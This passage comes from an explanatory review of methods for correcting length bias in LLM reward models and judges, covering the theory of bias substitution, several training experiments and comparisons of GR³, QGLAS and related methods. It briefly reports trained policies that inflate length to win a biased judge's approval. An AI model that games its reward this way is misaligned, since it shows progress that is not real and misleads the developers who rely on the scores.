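| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
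| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same judge, repair and test set, so they also have the same ranking accuracy, gap between easy and hard comparisons, and correlation between scores and true quality. Repairing several features at once doesn't avoid the problem if the developer still checks the result on fixed responses.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It assumes single-turn conversations, bounded scores and a policy that reaches the ideal solution of the KL objective. It also requires the test responses to come from a different source than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the effect of training by weighting each response by e^(r/β). That estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

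The labels are also slightly odd. The repair in the second row makes the policy less wordy, less overconfident and better, which most developers would call a success. It counts as contaminated because the definition covers any change in another spurious feature, including an improvement. The word "substitution" suggests that confidence rises when length falls. That requires the policy's longer responses to be its less confident ones, which is quite plausible because hedging adds words.

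### Measuring the trained policies

A second theorem shows that measurements on the two trained policies are enough to determine the outcome. If a developer knows the average true quality of each policy's responses and the average level of every spurious feature on a list, the outcome follows from the first table above. The theorem is almost true by definition, because the table consists of those averages. It is mainly useful for specifying what to measure.

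Lamparth and colleagues recommend using both the original and the repaired judge for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They would measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and report how the repair changed the spread of the scores. Because real measurements are never exactly zero, they treat changes within statistical noise as no change.

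A clean result covers only the features on the list, so a policy could have started adding more headings unnoticed if headings weren't listed. The method also uses only averages, so it would miss a policy that became much too confident on half of its answers and much too timid on the rest. True quality has to be measured without the judge under test, which is difficult for the open-ended requests that need a judge.

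### A length penalty that damaged the answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea in a real training run. They trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a set of chatbot prompts, using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the judge. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy's reward was

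r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four runs at each value. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those at the highest one:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

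Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. The penalty caused the damage, because training without it changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy.

If TriviaQA accuracy is a fair measure of true quality, this is harmful bias substitution as defined above. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and both changes may be direct results of terseness, since a model that writes less has less room to hedge or work out an answer. The experiment doesn't show that the policy sounded more confident because the judge rewarded confidence.

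The run also used a harsh length penalty. At eight points per 100 tokens, it was nearly twenty times the usual one point per 1,000 characters. The judge may not have needed the correction, because in *One Bias After Another* the same Skywork model already gave verbose mathematics answers lower scores. The run is therefore good evidence that a steep length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about the effects of carefully correcting a judge that does overrate length.

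Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, although a penalty on length could favor it. In a separate study of 14,375 responses from eight models, Lamparth and colleagues looked at advice to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt.

### Calibration and probe removal under best-of-N

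The same researchers re-tested two of the repairs described earlier, Huang and colleagues' fitted-curve calibration and the linear probe from *One Bias After Another*. They applied both repairs to five reward models and used the corrected scores for best-of-N selection.

On AlpacaEval's prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the correlation within prompts is the one that affects selection, and calibration often strengthened it. On AlpacaEval, it ended up negative for all four newer reward models, and further from zero than before for three of them. On school mathematics, it ended up positive for all five models, and larger than before for the four newer ones.

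The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one case. In the re-test, two declines exceeded the margin for noise. Lamparth and colleagues can't say whether overcorrection or bias substitution caused these declines, because they did not measure other features here. Probe removal did better, improving the selected responses with four of the five reward models.

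### What 30 published repairs measured

As mentioned earlier, none of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had enough evidence to certify success. The works fall short in different ways:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one reported setting | 5 |
| Quality rose in the trained or selected responses, but other features went unmeasured | 12 |
| No measure of quality in trained or selected responses | 13 |

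The first group includes the studies by Singhal, Bu and Huang and their colleagues. It also includes *One Bias After Another*, because probe removal did worse with one reward model. Three of the survey's authors helped write that paper.

None of the 30 works measured how confident the resulting policy sounded, even though confidence is one of the features a length repair is most likely to affect. The survey doesn't show that most repairs fail, because the 12 works in the middle row may well include successes whose developers didn't collect the evidence to prove them.

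### Length control within a group of responses

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and discourage length in the training algorithm. These methods usually use the advantage, which in GRPO is a response's reward minus the group's average, often divided by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

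NVIDIA used one such method, group-relative length control, for its 2025 model Nemotron 3 Nano. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, restate its formula:

adjusted reward = r + λ · (w − average w)

w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The weight w is 1 for the shortest response in the group and 0 for the longest. The method makes this adjustment separately for the model's reasoning and final answer, with λ = 0.5 for both. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a further bonus of 0.5, and so does the one with the shortest final answer, but only if its quality score is at or above the group's 80th percentile.

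NVIDIA reported that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. However, the quality condition applies only to the bonus. Four final answers of 100, 200, 300 and 500 words would receive adjustments of +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28, whatever their quality. If their scores before adjustment differ by only a few hundredths, length determines which answers training reinforces.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object to adding a length term at all. A policy can then make up for a bad answer by keeping it short. In their experiments, every strength of additive penalty they tried led to rapid shortening and worse results on the task. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), divides instead:

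adjusted reward = r / (1 + α · length / average length)

The higher an answer's reward, the more its length matters, and an answer with a reward of 0 gains nothing from being short. The rewards must not be negative, or longer answers do better. With α = 0.3, for example, a reward of −2 becomes −1.54 at average length but −1.25 at twice that length. Reward models can give negative scores, so a sigmoid function first converts all their scores to values between 0 and 1.

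On AIME 2024 competition problems, GR³ scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 with 12,885. These problems have checkable answers, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. When Li and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model, GR³ also kept the increase in reward while using fewer tokens, but they measured success by the reward model's own scores.

### Letting quality set the direction

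A judge's scores for open-ended answers often lie close together, and division can then reverse their order. Here is an invented group with α = 0.3:

| Score | Words | Advantage before GR³ | Advantage after GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 500 | +0.030 | −0.004 |
| 0.60 | 500 | +0.010 | −0.018 |
| 0.58 | 300 | −0.010 | +0.019 |
| 0.56 | 300 | −0.030 | +0.003 |

The advantages here are not divided by the standard deviation. All four have changed sign, so training would now discourage the two best answers and reinforce the two worst. GR³ guards against this by choosing α so that a top-scoring response of average length would normally keep its advantage. This group still passes that check because its best response is longer than average.

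When Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored responses, it reversed the sign of the advantage in 5.1% of cases with a reward model's scores, 18.6% with a rubric grader's and 11.5% with an LLM judge's. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, the rates fell to between 0.1% and 0.7%. A method that works for mathematics can therefore behave differently with a judge's graded scores.

These reversals affect the trained policy. Weng and colleagues measured how much of the average benchmark gain from ordinary training remained after they added length control. With GR³, 75.5% remained. When they set the advantage to zero wherever its sign had reversed, 86.8% remained, and responses were about the same length.

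Their own method, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), first computes the advantage from quality alone, then adds a bonus:

new advantage = quality advantage + strength · h

The value of h lies between 0 and 1, and is above zero only for responses that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such responses. As a result, a short bad answer gets no bonus, a long good answer is not penalized, and no advantage can change sign. The bonus is stronger when the favored responses have similar scores, so brevity matters most when they differ little in quality.

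With the researchers' main settings, if the second response in the table had 400 words instead of 500, the method would raise its advantage from 0.010 to about 0.015. The best response's advantage would stay at 0.030, still ahead of the second's.

The main comparison used the same Skywork reward model as Lamparth and colleagues, with settings chosen to give responses of similar length. These are the results for Qwen3 4B. Length includes the model's reasoning, and GPT-4.1 judged the difficult prompts and the creative writing.

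| Training | Checkable instructions | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality only | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 |
| Nemotron's method | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 2,877 |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |

QGLAS shortened responses by about a third and kept 102% of the average gain. With a larger policy, GLM-4.7-Flash, it kept 98.4%, while the other two methods kept around 70%. The length-control methods ranked in the same order across three training seeds with Qwen, and a second LLM judge ranked all four trained policies in the same order as GPT-4.1. But when the researchers increased the strength until responses were 46% shorter, QGLAS kept only 74% of the gain.

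The average also hides a drop in scores on checkable instructions. Qwen's score fell after training on quality alone and was slightly lower still with QGLAS. GLM fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with quality-only training and to 39.0 with QGLAS. When a rubric grader or an LLM judge supplied Qwen's rewards, its score rose above the starting level, so the reward model seems to have caused the drop.

QGLAS can't repair this kind of damage because it uses the judge's score as its measure of quality. If a judge overrates bold headings, responses with bold headings get positive advantages, and QGLAS keeps reinforcing them, favoring the shorter ones. It would also keep reinforcing a padded answer that the judge overrates. Weng and colleagues state that their method assumes a useful quality signal and that correcting a bad one is a separate problem.

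### A length target from a reference answer

Length is easier to control when each prompt comes with an example of a suitable answer. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) collected 351,000 sets of instructions from the web for tasks such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. They trained three models to write similar instructions. An LLM judge compared each attempt with the original and checked for any failure that would keep the user from reaching the goal.

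The judge was biased toward longer answers. Rewriting instructions to be wordier, while trying to add no new information, could raise their score. Across seven models' answers, an answer 10 percentage points longer relative to the reference had about 16% higher odds of passing, after accounting for the topic and the number of steps and resources.

Chang and colleagues therefore added a separate reward for staying close to the reference's length. The policies' answers stayed at about 1.0 times that length with this reward, but grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times without it. The policies trained without it also made large apparent gains on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to length gaming. Some of these gains may have been real, since missing times, quantities and temperatures are among the common serious failures, and adding them makes an answer longer.

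With the length reward, the three policies still improved by 10 to 13 points. The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and average results on 12 other benchmarks rose slightly. But this solution depends on having a reference, and some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no correct length to copy.

### Which results meet the standard

The second theorem needs only two policies to compare, so developers can apply it to length control in the training algorithm as well as to repairs of the judge. The table shows what the main experiments measured:

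| Experiment | Quality, apart from the training judge | Surface features |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues | TriviaQA and MMLU | Length, confidence, sycophancy |
| Calibration and probe removal under best-of-N | Win rate and accuracy in mathematics | Length |
| QGLAS, GR³ and Nemotron's method, Weng and colleagues | Checkable instructions and two LLM judges | Length |
| Length reward, Chang and colleagues | Two other LLM judges and 12 benchmarks | Length and step format |

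Only the length penalty has the evidence the framework requires, and that evidence shows a failure. Failure is easier to establish than success because a drop in quality and a change in one other feature are enough, whereas confirming success requires checking every feature on the list. NVIDIA's result would also need those checks.

The evidence for QGLAS is the strongest among the apparent successes because it covers two policies from different families and, for Qwen, repeated runs and three kinds of training judge. However, its advantage on open-ended prompts is still measured by LLM judges, which may share the training judge's bias toward certain styles. Because the policies already exist, measuring confidence, sycophancy and Markdown in their responses would take little work compared with training them.
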